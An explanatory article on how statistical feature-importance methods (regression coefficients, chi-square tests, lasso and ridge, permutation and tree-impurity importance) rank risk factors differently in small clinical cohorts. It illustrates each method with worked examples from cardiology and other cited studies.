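# Ranking risk factors in small clinical cohorts: how the choice of feature-importance method changes the result

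## What is a risk-factor ranking, and what can it rank?

A risk-factor ranking lists patient characteristics in order of how much each one contributes to predicting a medical outcome, such as death or readmission to hospital. To make one, researchers collect data on a group of patients, fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome, and apply an importance measure, a rule that gives each variable in the model one number. They then sort the variables by that number. Published articles usually show the ranking as a bar chart under a heading such as "most important risk factors".

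A predictor, also called a feature, is any variable that goes into the model, such as age or serum creatinine. A risk factor is a predictor associated with a higher chance of the outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome.

A typical example is a Belgrade study, *Impact of MetS on Long-Term Prognosis Among STEMI Patients Treated with pPCI* (Lović, Đorđević and colleagues, 2026), which followed 506 people for ten years after a severe heart attack. One outcome was later hospital admission for heart failure, which occurred in 53 people. The models received 16 predictors, including age, ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat), peak creatine kinase (a blood marker of muscle damage) and the SYNTAX score, which grades disease in the coronary arteries. Two more predictors described metabolic syndrome, a cluster of five abnormalities that includes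 a large waist and high blood glucose. One was the number of criteria a patient met, from zero to five, and the other was the yes/no diagnosis, which requires at least three.

The number of criteria ranked third among predictors of heart failure by impurity importance, which credits a predictor for the splits it makes in decision trees. It ranked second by mean absolute SHAP, the average size of its contribution to patients' predictions, and first by permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when its values are shuffled among patients. Many studies report this kind of ranking. *Machine learning can predict survival of patients with heart failure* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) is a well-known example, which singled out serum creatinine and ejection fraction in a cohort of 299 patients.

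### Patients, events and models

These studies are observational cohorts, in which researchers record what happens to a group of patients without assigning anyone a treatment. Each patient who has the outcome counts as one event. The number of events limits a model more than the number of patients does. For example, a model of heart-failure admissions fitted to the Belgrade cohort has only 53 events for 16 predictors, or 3.3 events per predictor.

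A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per variable. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* explains that the variable count should include every coefficient the researchers considered, even those they later dropped. It also warns that meeting the rule doesn't guarantee a decent model, because the rule doesn't account for how common the outcome is or how strongly the predictors predict it. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a review of 119 studies from July 2020, found that about three quarters had fewer than ten events per variable. Machine-learning models may need many more, often over 200 according to *Prediction models for child and adolescent mental health*. At 200 events per variable, a model with 16 predictors would need 3,200 events.

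Four kinds of model account for most of the rankings. Logistic regression multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's probability of the outcome, the x's are the predictors and the b's are the coefficients. Cox regression uses a similar sum to model the hazard, which is the rate at which events occur among patients who have not yet had one. This lets it handle patients with different lengths of follow-up. It gives results as hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means twice the rate.

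The other two models consist of decision trees, which sort patients by a series of yes/no splits such as "ejection fraction below 40%". A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a different random sample of patients, with a random subset of predictors considered at each split. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. Both can detect thresholds and interactions that nobody specified in advance.

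That flexibility makes it easier to overfit, or to treat random noise in the data as a signal. An overfitted model does well on the patients used to build it and worse on anyone else, so researchers test models on patients they kept out of the fitting, called held-out data. In cross-validation, they divide the cohort into parts, often ten, and hold out each part in turn.

The usual test score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than for a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model separates the two groups perfectly.

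In *Building a SHAP interpretable prediction model for stroke-associated pneumonia*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used seven predictors to predict pneumonia in 290 patients with bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm. Their random forest's AUC fell from 1.000 on the 203 training patients to 0.704 on the 87 held-out patients (95% confidence interval 0.559 to 0.849), while logistic regression's fell only from 0.765 to 0.753. They nevertheless took their ranking from the forest. In *Prevalence and clinical correlates of diabetes in hospitalized heart failure patients*, white blood cell count ranked first in two models with test AUCs of 0.622 and 0.656. Both models separate patients poorly, so their agreement is weak evidence that white cell count matters.

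Clinical predictors also tend to be correlated, sometimes because they are calculated from the same measurements. *Association and limited incremental discrimination of the systemic coagulation-inflammation index* reports a SHAP ranking of 23 predictors of coronary artery disease burden in which three of the top five were inflammation indices (SIRI, NLR and SII). All three use the same neutrophil and lymphocyte counts. A model can draw the shared information from any of them, so the ranking depends on how credit for that information is divided among them.

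### From one patient's score to a cohort's ranking

Some importance measures, such as SHAP, start by explaining the prediction for a single patient. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10% and one patient's predicted risk is 15%. SHAP divides the difference of 5 percentage points among the patient's risk factors, so that age adds 2 points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medication subtracts 1. A ranking for the cohort has to combine hundreds of such explanations, usually by averaging the size of each factor's contributions and ignoring their sign.

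An average across the cohort may describe few of its patients well. In the pneumonia study, body mass index had the highest mean SHAP value, 0.0706, but its mean was 0.091 among patients aged 60 or over and 0.052 among younger patients. A predictor that matters a great deal for only a few patients, such as a rare but dangerous condition, can also rank near the bottom for the cohort.

Turning the scores into ranks loses the size of the gaps. These are the seven mean SHAP values that Zhang and colleagues reported:

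| Rank | Predictor | Mean SHAP value | Gap to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Body mass index | 0.0706 | 0.0144 |
| 2 | Age | 0.0562 | 0.0043 |
| 3 | Systemic inflammation response index | 0.0519 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | Hunt–Hess score (severity of the bleed) | 0.0479 | 0.0014 |
| 5 | D-dimer (a clotting marker) | 0.0465 | 0.0007 |
| 6 | Aspartate aminotransferase | 0.0458 | 0.0134 |
| 7 | Lactate dehydrogenase | 0.0324 | – |

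The gap between first and second place is about twenty times the gap between fifth and sixth, yet each counts as one rank. When the team filled in missing values a different way, the score for body mass index fell from 0.0706 to 0.0682. That drop of 0.0024 is larger than the gap between fourth and sixth place. Body mass index stayed well ahead, but a change of that size would be enough to reorder the factors in the middle of the table.

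### Three questions a ranking may be meant to answer

Even if the scores were exact, the meaning of a high score would be unclear, because "important" has several senses. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish these senses by what would make a predictor irrelevant. It might have no influence on the fitted model's output, carry no information about the outcome, add nothing to the best achievable prediction, or have no effect on the outcome when someone changes it. These conditions coincide in simple settings, but not when predictors are correlated or share causes with the outcome. For a clinical ranking, they reduce to three questions.

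A risk-factor ranking can show how much a fitted model relies on each predictor. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this model reliance. On their scale, a predictor scores 2 if scrambling its values doubles the model's error and 1 if scrambling leaves the error unchanged. A hospital needs this information when it checks a risk calculator it already uses. The scores apply only to that model, and another model with the same accuracy may rely on different predictors.

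**How much predictive information does the predictor carry in the population?** Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define this as how much less accurate the best possible prediction would be without the predictor. The definition doesn't depend on any particular model. They point out that a valuable predictor can look unimportant because one algorithm makes little use of it.

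"Carrying information" can mean two things. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all, or which are still worth measuring once the others are known. Two blood tests that track the same process can both be associated with the disease, even though neither is worth measuring once the other is known.

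**What would change the outcome if someone altered it?** This is the causal question, and prediction alone cannot answer it. For example, smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so yellow fingers can predict the cancer without causing it (Schooling and Jones, 2018, *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*).

Researchers often assume that a predictor's importance to a fitted model is also its importance in the population. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, studied when this is justified for one pair of methods that compare predictions with and without a predictor. They proved that the two importances converge if both fitted models approach the best possible predictions quickly enough as the sample grows, but they caution that the two can still differ in modest samples. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance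 Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, split the total error in an importance estimate into two parts. Model error arises because the fitted model is not the ideal one, and estimation error arises because researchers compute the importance from a limited set of test patients. Both are a concern in a small cohort, which has few patients for either fitting or testing.

In the Belgrade study, the boosted-tree model hardly used the yes/no diagnosis of metabolic syndrome to predict heart failure, although the diagnosis was clearly informative about that outcome. The diagnosis had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.07, compared with 0.48 for ejection fraction and 0.32 for the number of metabolic syndrome criteria. Of the patients with the diagnosis, 16.7% were later admitted for heart failure, compared with 5.9% of the rest. In a Cox model that adjusted for age, ejection fraction and four other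 predictors, the diagnosis had a hazard ratio of 2.86 (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 5.22).

The two findings are compatible because the boosted-tree model included the number of criteria as well as the diagnosis, while the Cox model left the number out. Anyone who knows that a patient meets four criteria already knows the diagnosis, so the diagnosis can add nothing to the count. It is still informative on its own, though a reader who saw only the SHAP chart might wrongly conclude that it carries little information about heart failure. Nobody has shown that treating the syndrome would cut the risk by almost two thirds, as a reader might conclude from the hazard ratio alone. Lović and colleagues state that their data cannot show whether treating the components of the syndrome would prevent heart failure, and that answering this question needs intervention studies.

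### How to measure agreement between two rankings

Comparing importance measures, or the same measure in different samples, requires a number for how far two rankings agree. Rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones, with values near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between a predictor's two ranks. For n predictors without ties,

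rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The Belgrade study gives scores from both impurity importance and permutation importance for these five predictors of heart failure, ranked here among themselves:

| Predictor | Impurity score | Rank | Permutation score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction | 0.200 | 1 | 0.020 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Peak creatine kinase | 0.120 | 2 | 0.014 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
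| Number of criteria | 0.118 | 3 | 0.035 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Age | 0.084 | 4 | 0.026 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SYNTAX score | 0.080 | 5 | 0.014 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so rho = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2.

Kendall's tau instead compares the order of each pair of predictors in the two rankings. Five predictors form ten pairs, of which six are in the same order in both rankings and four are reversed. The reversed pairs are those that combine ejection fraction or creatine kinase with age or the number of criteria. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (6 − 4)/10, which is also 0.2.

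Top-k overlap is the number of predictors that appear in the top k of both rankings, divided by k. The two top threes share ejection fraction and the number of criteria, so their overlap is 2/3. The two top twos share no predictors, so their overlap is 0. On average, two random orderings of n predictors have k²/n predictors in common in their top k. For the top three of five, that is 1.8 predictors, or an overlap of 0.6, so 2/3 is barely better than chance.

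Lović and colleagues described their rankings for heart failure as concordant because one predictor, the number of criteria, was in the top three by every measure. However, the order of the leading predictors agreed very little across measures. Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. The impurity scores are averages from a random forest and a boosted model of a yes/no outcome, while the permutation scores come from a forest that predicts time to the event.

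With so few predictors, a small change in order can also shift these rank correlations noticeably. Creatine kinase and the SYNTAX score tie at 0.014 in the permutation column, and the table lists them in the study's order. Swapping the two would lower rho from 0.2 to −0.1 and tau to 0.

Rank correlation and top-k overlap both ignore the sizes of the scores. Creatine kinase has an impurity importance of 0.120 and the number of criteria has 0.118, with confidence intervals that almost coincide (0.097 to 0.150 and 0.092 to 0.148), yet rho still counts them as a full rank apart. For this reason, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen score the rankings in their simulations on relative magnitude, order, and which predictors reach the top.

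## How do regression coefficients rank predictors?

The simplest way to rank the predictors in a regression model is to sort them by the size of their coefficients. That order depends on the units of measurement, so researchers usually rescale the coefficients first or rank by a test statistic instead.

### What a coefficient measures

The weighted sum in a logistic regression is the logarithm of the odds. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the risk, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. If a predictor x₁ rises by one unit and every other predictor stays the same, the log odds change by its coefficient b₁, which multiplies the odds by exp(b₁), the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 10% risk to about 18% and a 50% risk to about 67%. Rankings use the absolute value of the coefficient because an odds ratio of 0.5 is as strong as an odds ratio of 2.

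In Cox regression, exp(b₁) is the hazard ratio, and the problems of scale and adjustment are the same.

A coefficient measures how the predicted outcome differs between patients who differ in one predictor but match on the others in the model. It is not by itself a causal effect.

### How units change the order

An odds ratio of 1.05 per year of age is equivalent to 1.63 per decade, so a yes/no predictor with an odds ratio of 1.4 would rank above age measured in years but below age measured in decades.

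Two analyses of the same 251 men show how much a change of units can alter the ranking. Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler (2018), in *Variable selection*, used linear regression to predict body-fat percentage from 13 predictors. Wrist circumference had the largest coefficient, −1.838 per centimetre. Height (−0.108 per centimetre) came tenth and age (0.074 per year) eleventh. Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, recorded height in decimetres and age in decades. Converting the first model to those units changes its coefficients to −1.08 for height and 0.74 for age, which moves height to second and age to fourth but leaves the model's predictions and p-values unchanged.

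Small units can also make a substantial association look negligible. *Nocturnal sleep duration, clinical activity score, and thyroid functional remission*, a study of patients treated with radioactive iodine for Graves' disease, reports an odds ratio of 0.957 per month of thyroid eye disease. Over a year, this compounds to 0.59.

### Putting predictors on a common scale

The usual fix is to multiply each coefficient by its predictor's standard deviation, which gives the change in the log odds for a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor. Padmanabhan and colleagues call these standardised coefficients a straightforward measure of importance in linear models. They also loosely describe them as odds ratios, but a standardised coefficient of 0.3 corresponds to an odds ratio of exp(0.3), or 1.35.

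Standardising works poorly for yes/no predictors. If half the patients have a factor, its standard deviation is 0.5, so a one-standard-deviation rise is only half the step from "no" to "yes". Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, therefore proposes dividing numeric predictors by two standard deviations and leaving yes/no predictors as they are. Both kinds of coefficient then correspond to a move from a low value to a high one.

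*Ranking Predictors in Logistic Regression* (Thompson, 2009) gives an example where the choice matters, a model of obesity in 3,842 participants in a US health survey. The sample is much larger than a small clinical cohort, so chance has less influence on the order of the predictors. The last column below shows the result of applying Gelman's rule to Thompson's estimates.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Rank, raw | Rank, per standard deviation | Rank, Gelman's rule |
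|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American (yes/no) | 0.523 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| College graduate (yes/no) | −0.429 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Female (yes/no) | 0.334 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Ate breakfast (yes/no) | −0.193 | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| Married (yes/no) | 0.184 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Age (years) | 0.00427 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Protein (g per day) | 0.00353 | 7= | 8 | 8 |
| Fat (g per day) | 0.00353 | 7= | 6 | 6 |
| Energy (kcal per day) | −0.00021 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
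| Potassium (mg per day) | −0.00020 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Sodium (mg per day) | 0.00011 | 11 | 4 | 5 |

The five yes/no predictors take the top five places in the raw ranking because one unit covers their whole range, whereas one milligram of potassium is a trivial amount. Potassium would rank fourth if Thompson had recorded it in grams. It ranks first when coefficients are expressed per standard deviation and second under Gelman's rule.

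Leaving a rare yes/no factor unscaled gives it more weight than a numeric predictor gets. The standard deviation of a yes/no predictor is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of patients who have the factor, so for a factor present in 10% of patients, two standard deviations are only 0.6. Gelman acknowledges this and says that neither automatic rule solves every problem of interpretation.

Some clinical papers instead report odds ratios across the interquartile range, exp(b × IQR), which compare a patient at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. This suits skewed laboratory markers, because a few extreme values can inflate the standard deviation but barely move the quartiles. It fails for a yes/no factor present in fewer than a quarter of patients, because both quartiles are zero, so analysts have to compare "yes" with "no". That comparison tends to favour yes/no factors because it covers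 their full range, while the interquartile range of a bell-shaped numeric predictor covers only about 1.35 standard deviations.

All these scales depend on who is in the cohort. Suppose age has a coefficient of 0.05 per year. Its standardised coefficient is 0.60 in a cohort of adults of all ages, with a standard deviation of 12 years, but 0.25 in a cohort of people over 70, with a standard deviation of 5 years. Age could rank several places lower in the older cohort even though each extra year adds the same risk in both.

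### Ranking by p-value or chi-square

Many studies avoid choosing a scale by ranking predictors by p-value or by the chi-square statistic used to calculate it. The Wald chi-square is the square of the coefficient divided by its standard error, (b/SE)². The likelihood-ratio chi-square is twice the drop in the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, when the analyst refits the model without the predictor.

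A change of units multiplies the coefficient and its standard error by the same factor, so their ratio and the Wald chi-square, which is that ratio squared, stay the same. In the body-fat model, age has a Wald chi-square of (0.074/0.032)² = 5.3 whether it is measured in years or decades. It ranks third, behind abdomen circumference (97) and wrist circumference (12). Wrist circumference ranks below abdomen circumference, despite having a coefficient twice as large, because the model estimates that coefficient much less precisely.

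These statistics combine the size of an association with the precision of its estimate. As Thompson notes, a p-value shows how strong the evidence is that some association exists, and says nothing about how large it is. A common factor with a modest association can therefore outrank a rare factor with a strong one. Here is an invented cohort of 400 patients, of whom 80 have the outcome:

| | Rare factor | Common factor |
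|---|---|---|
| Patients with the factor | 8 | 200 |
| Outcomes among them | 4 (50%) | 52 (26%) |
| Outcomes among the rest | 76 of 392 (19%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 4.2 (1.0 to 17.0) | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.6) |
| Wald chi-square | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Likelihood-ratio chi-square | 3.7 | 9.1 |

The rare factor ranks first by odds ratio, but the common factor ranks first by chi-square. In a cohort ten times larger with the same percentages, both chi-squares would be ten times larger, so their order would not change. The chi-square ranking makes sense for predicting outcomes across the whole cohort, because the common factor helps to separate far more patients. The odds ratio is more useful to a doctor seeing one patient with the rare factor.

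The Wald and likelihood-ratio chi-squares can also disagree in small samples. For the rare factor, the Wald test gives p = 0.047 and the likelihood-ratio test gives p = 0.056, so only the Wald result is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Thompson warns that the Wald statistic can perform poorly in small and medium samples. Harrell calls likelihood-ratio tests better in *Regression Modeling Strategies*, the manual for a regression software package.

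Correlation between predictors also affects chi-square rankings, because it inflates standard errors. In the obesity model, energy intake ranked third by coefficient per standard deviation but eighth by Wald test. Calories come partly from fat and protein, which are also in the model, so the data contain little information about people who differ in energy intake but match on both. Gelman cites an older, related objection to standardised coefficients, which is that they use a predictor's overall standard deviation even though the coefficient describes what happens when the other predictors stay fixed. A full standard deviation of energy intake is a large difference between two people who eat the same amounts of fat and protein.

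Chi-square has a clear advantage for predictors that need more than one coefficient, such as blood group or age with a curved effect. SAS, a statistical software company, points out that a categorical predictor has several standardised coefficients, which may vary considerably. Padmanabhan and colleagues combined such coefficients by taking the square root of their summed squares, but the resulting score depends on which category is the reference. With three categories whose log odds are 0, 1 and 1, the score is 1.41 if the first is the reference and 1 if the second is. A single chi-square test of all the coefficients together gives the same result whichever category is the reference.

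A predictor with more coefficients, or degrees of freedom, has more chances to fit noise. If it is unrelated to the outcome, its chi-square will average about one per degree of freedom. Harrell's software therefore ranks predictors by chi-square minus degrees of freedom by default. A predictor with a chi-square of 11 on 4 degrees of freedom scores 7, so it ranks below one with a chi-square of 9 on 1 degree of freedom, which scores 8, even though its chi-square is higher.

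### One predictor at a time, or all together

Researchers can also fit a separate model for each predictor, which gives a univariable ranking. The multivariable ranking, from one model with all the predictors, can look very different. Heinze and colleagues show this with four models of body fat:

| Predictors in the model | Weight (per kg) | Height (per cm) | Abdomen (per cm) | Variance explained (adjusted R²) |
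|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.420 | – | – | 38% |
| Weight, height | 0.582 | −0.586 | – | 54% |
| Weight, abdomen | −0.292 | – | 0.979 | 72% |
| Weight, height, abdomen | −0.215 | −0.096 | 0.910 | 72% |

Weight becomes a stronger predictor when height is added to the model, probably because an extra kilogram is more likely to be fat if it isn't explained by being taller. Its coefficient changes sign when abdomen circumference is added, possibly because heavier men with the same waist carry more muscle and bone. Height has a Wald chi-square of 89 when weight is the only other predictor, and 2.4 when abdomen circumference is also included. All of these coefficients are valid because each describes a different comparison. In logistic and Cox models, adding a predictor can change another predictor's coefficient even when the two are uncorrelated.

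A predictor may also look useless until others are added to the model. In Thompson's data, protein intake alone achieved about 0.01% of the full model's improvement in fit, the lowest share of the 11 predictors, but in the joint model it ranked seventh by Wald test (p = 0.019). Eating breakfast fell from fifth alone to tenth in the joint model.

This is a problem for studies that rank only the predictors that pass a univariable test. Such a filter would have kept protein intake out of the joint model. The practice is common. In *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026) found that 30 of the 92 surgical prediction studies that reported selecting predictors had used methods that test each one separately. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) describes a belief among non-statisticians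 that a predictor must be significant on its own before it can enter a joint model.

*Risk factors and a predictive model for delayed extubation in children*, a study of heart surgery, filtered predictors this way before two more rounds of selection, and described the sequence as well established and recommended in guidelines. Statisticians offer little support for the first step. Heinze and colleagues advise against it in general, and *Review of guidance papers on regression modeling in statistical series* found that none of the medical journal series it examined recommended it, although one article used it in an example.

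Other methods, including those in *Determining the Relative Importance of Predictors in Logistic Regression*, divide the explained variation among correlated predictors as a compromise between univariable and multivariable rankings. Some do this by averaging over the orders in which the predictors could enter the model.

### What ridge and lasso penalties do to the order

With few events, ordinary regression tends to produce coefficients that are too large. Penalised regression counters this by adding a cost for large coefficients. For a numeric outcome and standardised predictors, the two common versions minimise:

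- Ridge: ½ × mean squared error + (λ/2) × (b₁² + b₂² + …)
- Lasso: ½ × mean squared error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. Penalised logistic and Cox models replace the squared error with their own measures of fit.

If the predictors are uncorrelated, ridge divides every standardised coefficient by 1 + λ. The lasso moves each one towards zero by λ and sets any smaller than λ to zero. Neither method changes the order of the remaining predictors, as long as the coefficients stay on the standardised scale.

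However, software often converts the coefficients back to the original units before reporting them, and this can change their order. Suppose a common factor raises the outcome by 1.0 and is present in 50% of patients, while a rare factor raises it by 1.5 and is present in 5%. Their standardised coefficients are 0.50 and 0.33. A lasso with λ = 0.25 reduces these to 0.25 and 0.08, or 0.50 and 0.35 in the original units. In those units, the penalty has moved the rare factor from first to second. Ridge would shrink both coefficients by the same proportion and leave the rare factor first.

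Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derived this dependence on how common a factor is. They show that the lasso treats common and rare factors equally if the analyst divides yes/no predictors by their variance, q(1 − q), instead of their standard deviation, though the estimates become noisier. Scaling can also change which predictors the lasso keeps. In one dataset, the five predictors with the largest coefficients under standard-deviation scaling all had coefficients of zero when Larsson and Wallin instead divided each predictor by its largest absolute value.

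Correlation between predictors changes their order even on the standardised scale. In the following invented example, markers A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and marker C is uncorrelated with both. The markers and the numeric outcome are all standardised.

| Model | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each marker alone | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.28 | A, B, C |
| All three, no penalty | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.28 | A, C, B |
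| All three, ridge (λ = 1) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | A, B, C |
| All three, lasso (λ = 0.2) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 | A, C (B dropped) |

The lasso drops B because splitting the weight between two similar markers does not lower its penalty. If A and B were identical, predictions would depend only on the sum of their coefficients, and for a sum of 0.4 the penalty would be the same for 0.4 and 0 as for 0.2 and 0.2. When the markers differ slightly, a small advantage in fit can be enough to give one of them all the weight. Swapping the figures 0.50 and 0.47 would make the lasso keep B and drop A.

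Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared coefficients, so it splits the weight evenly between identical markers. Splitting a total coefficient of 0.4 evenly gives a penalty of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, compared with 0.4² + 0² = 0.16 when one marker has the full coefficient. As the ridge penalty gets stronger, the ranking approaches the univariable one, because each coefficient becomes nearly proportional to that predictor's own correlation with the outcome.

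In the Graves' disease study, the lasso and univariable tests ranked two predictors in opposite orders. Tested alone, the duration of eye disease had a slightly smaller p-value (0.005) than the duration of Graves' disease (0.008). The lasso set the coefficient for eye-disease duration to zero and kept the duration of Graves' disease, with a standardised coefficient of −0.061. The predictors in that study were only modestly correlated, so a lasso can reverse the order of two closely ranked predictors even when they are not near-duplicates, as A and B are.

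A zero coefficient from the lasso is weak evidence that a predictor carries no information, because excluded predictors are often correlated with ones that stayed in the model. Kammer and colleagues make this point about the body-fat data, where the lasso kept 11 of the 13 predictors. Heinze and colleagues advise against selecting predictors at all in cohorts with ten or fewer events per variable. They suggest keeping every predictor and shrinking the coefficients, for example with ridge, but caution that the resulting bias can make individual coefficients hard to interpret.

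## How do permutation, removal and tree-split measures rank predictors?

Random forests and boosted trees have no coefficients to sort, so researchers rank predictors by how much worse the predictions get when they scramble a predictor's values or leave that predictor out. They can also rank predictors by how well the trees' splits on each one separate patients with and without the outcome.

### Permutation importance

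The statistician Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works with any fitted model:

1. Predict the outcome for every patient and calculate the average error.
2. Shuffle one predictor's values among the patients and leave everything else in place.
3. Predict again with the same model and calculate the new average error.
4. Subtract the old error from the new one.

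As a formula, the importance of predictor j is

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with a shuffled value of j)) − (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Here f is the fitted model, n is the number of patients, yᵢ is patient i's outcome, xᵢ is that patient's predictor values, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The model-reliance score of Fisher and colleagues is the ratio of the same two errors and gives the same order of predictors for a single model.

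*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that in a linear regression with squared-error loss, a predictor's permutation importance averages 2 × b² × the predictor's variance, where b is its coefficient. Permutation importance therefore ranks predictors in the same order as the absolute values of their standardised coefficients.

Whether a predictor looks important at all can depend on the choice of loss. Suppose a model gives four patients risks of 40%, 10%, 20% and 10%, and only the first patient has the outcome. Shuffling the predictor's values changes these risks to 20%, 30%, 10% and 10%.

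| Loss | Before | After | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification (cut-off at 50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.105 | 0.188 | 0.083 |
| Log-loss | 0.338 | 0.544 | 0.207 |
| 1 − AUC | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Misclassification changes only when a patient's predicted risk crosses the cut-off. It is therefore a poor choice for rare outcomes such as heart-failure admission in the Belgrade cohort, where few predicted risks are likely to exceed 50%. Squared error and log-loss respond to any change in risk, and log-loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The AUC changes only if a patient with the outcome and a patient without it swap order when ranked by predicted risk. Survival models usually use the concordance index, a version of the AUC for patients with different lengths of follow-up.

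Each shuffle is random, so a second run can rank the predictors differently. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) advise repeating the analysis with several random seeds before interpreting it. Averaging over many shuffles removes this randomness, but the scores still depend on which patients happen to be in the cohort.

Scores can also be negative, when the scrambled values happen to predict slightly better than the real ones. Lu and Ishwaran (2017) give a clinical example in *A Machine Learning Alternative to P-values*, using a measure similar to permutation importance. They fitted Cox models to 2,231 patients with heart failure, of whom 742 died, and set each predictor's coefficient to zero instead of shuffling its values. Peak oxygen uptake during exercise ranked first among the 39 predictors, with concordance falling by 1.94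 percentage points. Twenty-two predictors had negative scores, the lowest being −0.11.

The negative scores give a rough idea of how large a score can be by chance. Ejection fraction ranked eleventh with a score of 0.11, which is no further from zero than the lowest negative score, so its rank means little. A previous heart attack scored −0.03, even though its p-value in the Cox model was 0.012.

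### Training patients or held-out patients?

Permutation importance calculated on the patients used to fit the model shows which predictors the model relies on. Calculating it on held-out patients shows whether that reliance helps to predict new cases.

Permutation importance can differ greatly between training and held-out patients if the model overfits. For example, the random forest that Zhang and colleagues used to predict pneumonia ranked its training patients perfectly but did much worse on held-out patients. When the ranking is already perfect, shuffling a predictor can only lower the AUC or leave it unchanged, so a predictor that only helped the forest memorise individual patients can get a positive score. On held-out patients, shuffling such a predictor makes no difference on average because the memorised details are useless.

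Holding patients out for testing leaves fewer to fit the model, which is a problem in a small cohort. Random forests offer an alternative because each tree grows on a bootstrap sample, which contains about 63% of the patients on average. The other 37%, called the out-of-bag patients, are used to test that tree. The software shuffles the predictor's values among them, measures the loss of accuracy and averages the result over all the trees. Lu and Ishwaran did the same with 1,000 Cox models, each fitted to a different bootstrap sample.

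### Impurity importance

Impurity importance is calculated during fitting, so it needs no test patients. Each split in a tree divides a group of patients into two groups with more similar outcomes. For a yes/no outcome, the Gini impurity of a group is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of patients with the outcome. It is 0 if all the patients have the same outcome and 0.5 if half have each outcome.

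For example, a group of 100 patients with 20 deaths has an impurity of 0.32. Suppose a split on ejection fraction separates 30 patients with 12 deaths from 70 patients with 8 deaths. The new groups have impurities of 0.48 and 0.20, with a size-weighted average of 0.286. The software credits ejection fraction with the decrease, 0.034. It weights each decrease by the share of patients who reach the split, adds up the weighted decreases for each predictor and averages the totals over the trees.

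The tree-split measure favours predictors with many distinct values. A tree chooses the best available split, so a predictor with more possible splits has more chances to appear useful by luck. A yes/no predictor has one possible split, while a blood test with a different value for each of 120 patients has 119. A predictor with unordered categories can have far more, because a tree may divide the categories into two sets in any way. There are 7 ways to divide 4 categories, 511 ways to divide 10 and 524,287 ways to divide 20.

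Strobl and colleagues measured the effect in simulated cohorts of 120 observations. One predictor was continuous and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None was related to the outcome, so all five should have scored the same. Over 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories. They then made the two-category predictor informative, with a 30% chance of the outcome in one category and 70% in the other. Its average impurity score barely rose, and the measure still failed to identify it as informative.

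Permutation importance did better, but the number of categories affected it too. Uninformative predictors scored about zero on average, but the scores of those with many categories varied more from run to run, so one of them could easily come first by chance. When the two risks were 40% and 60%, the informative predictor ranked first in only 41% of runs. At 45% and 55%, it ranked first in 19% of runs, which is no better than picking one of the five at random.

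A modified forest raised the figure from 41% to 73%. It chooses the predictor for each split with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories. It also draws the patients for each tree without replacement, because duplicates in a bootstrap sample exaggerate chance associations. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) instead corrected impurity importance itself in *The revival of the Gini importance?*. Their version is almost as fast as the original and also works for survival forests.

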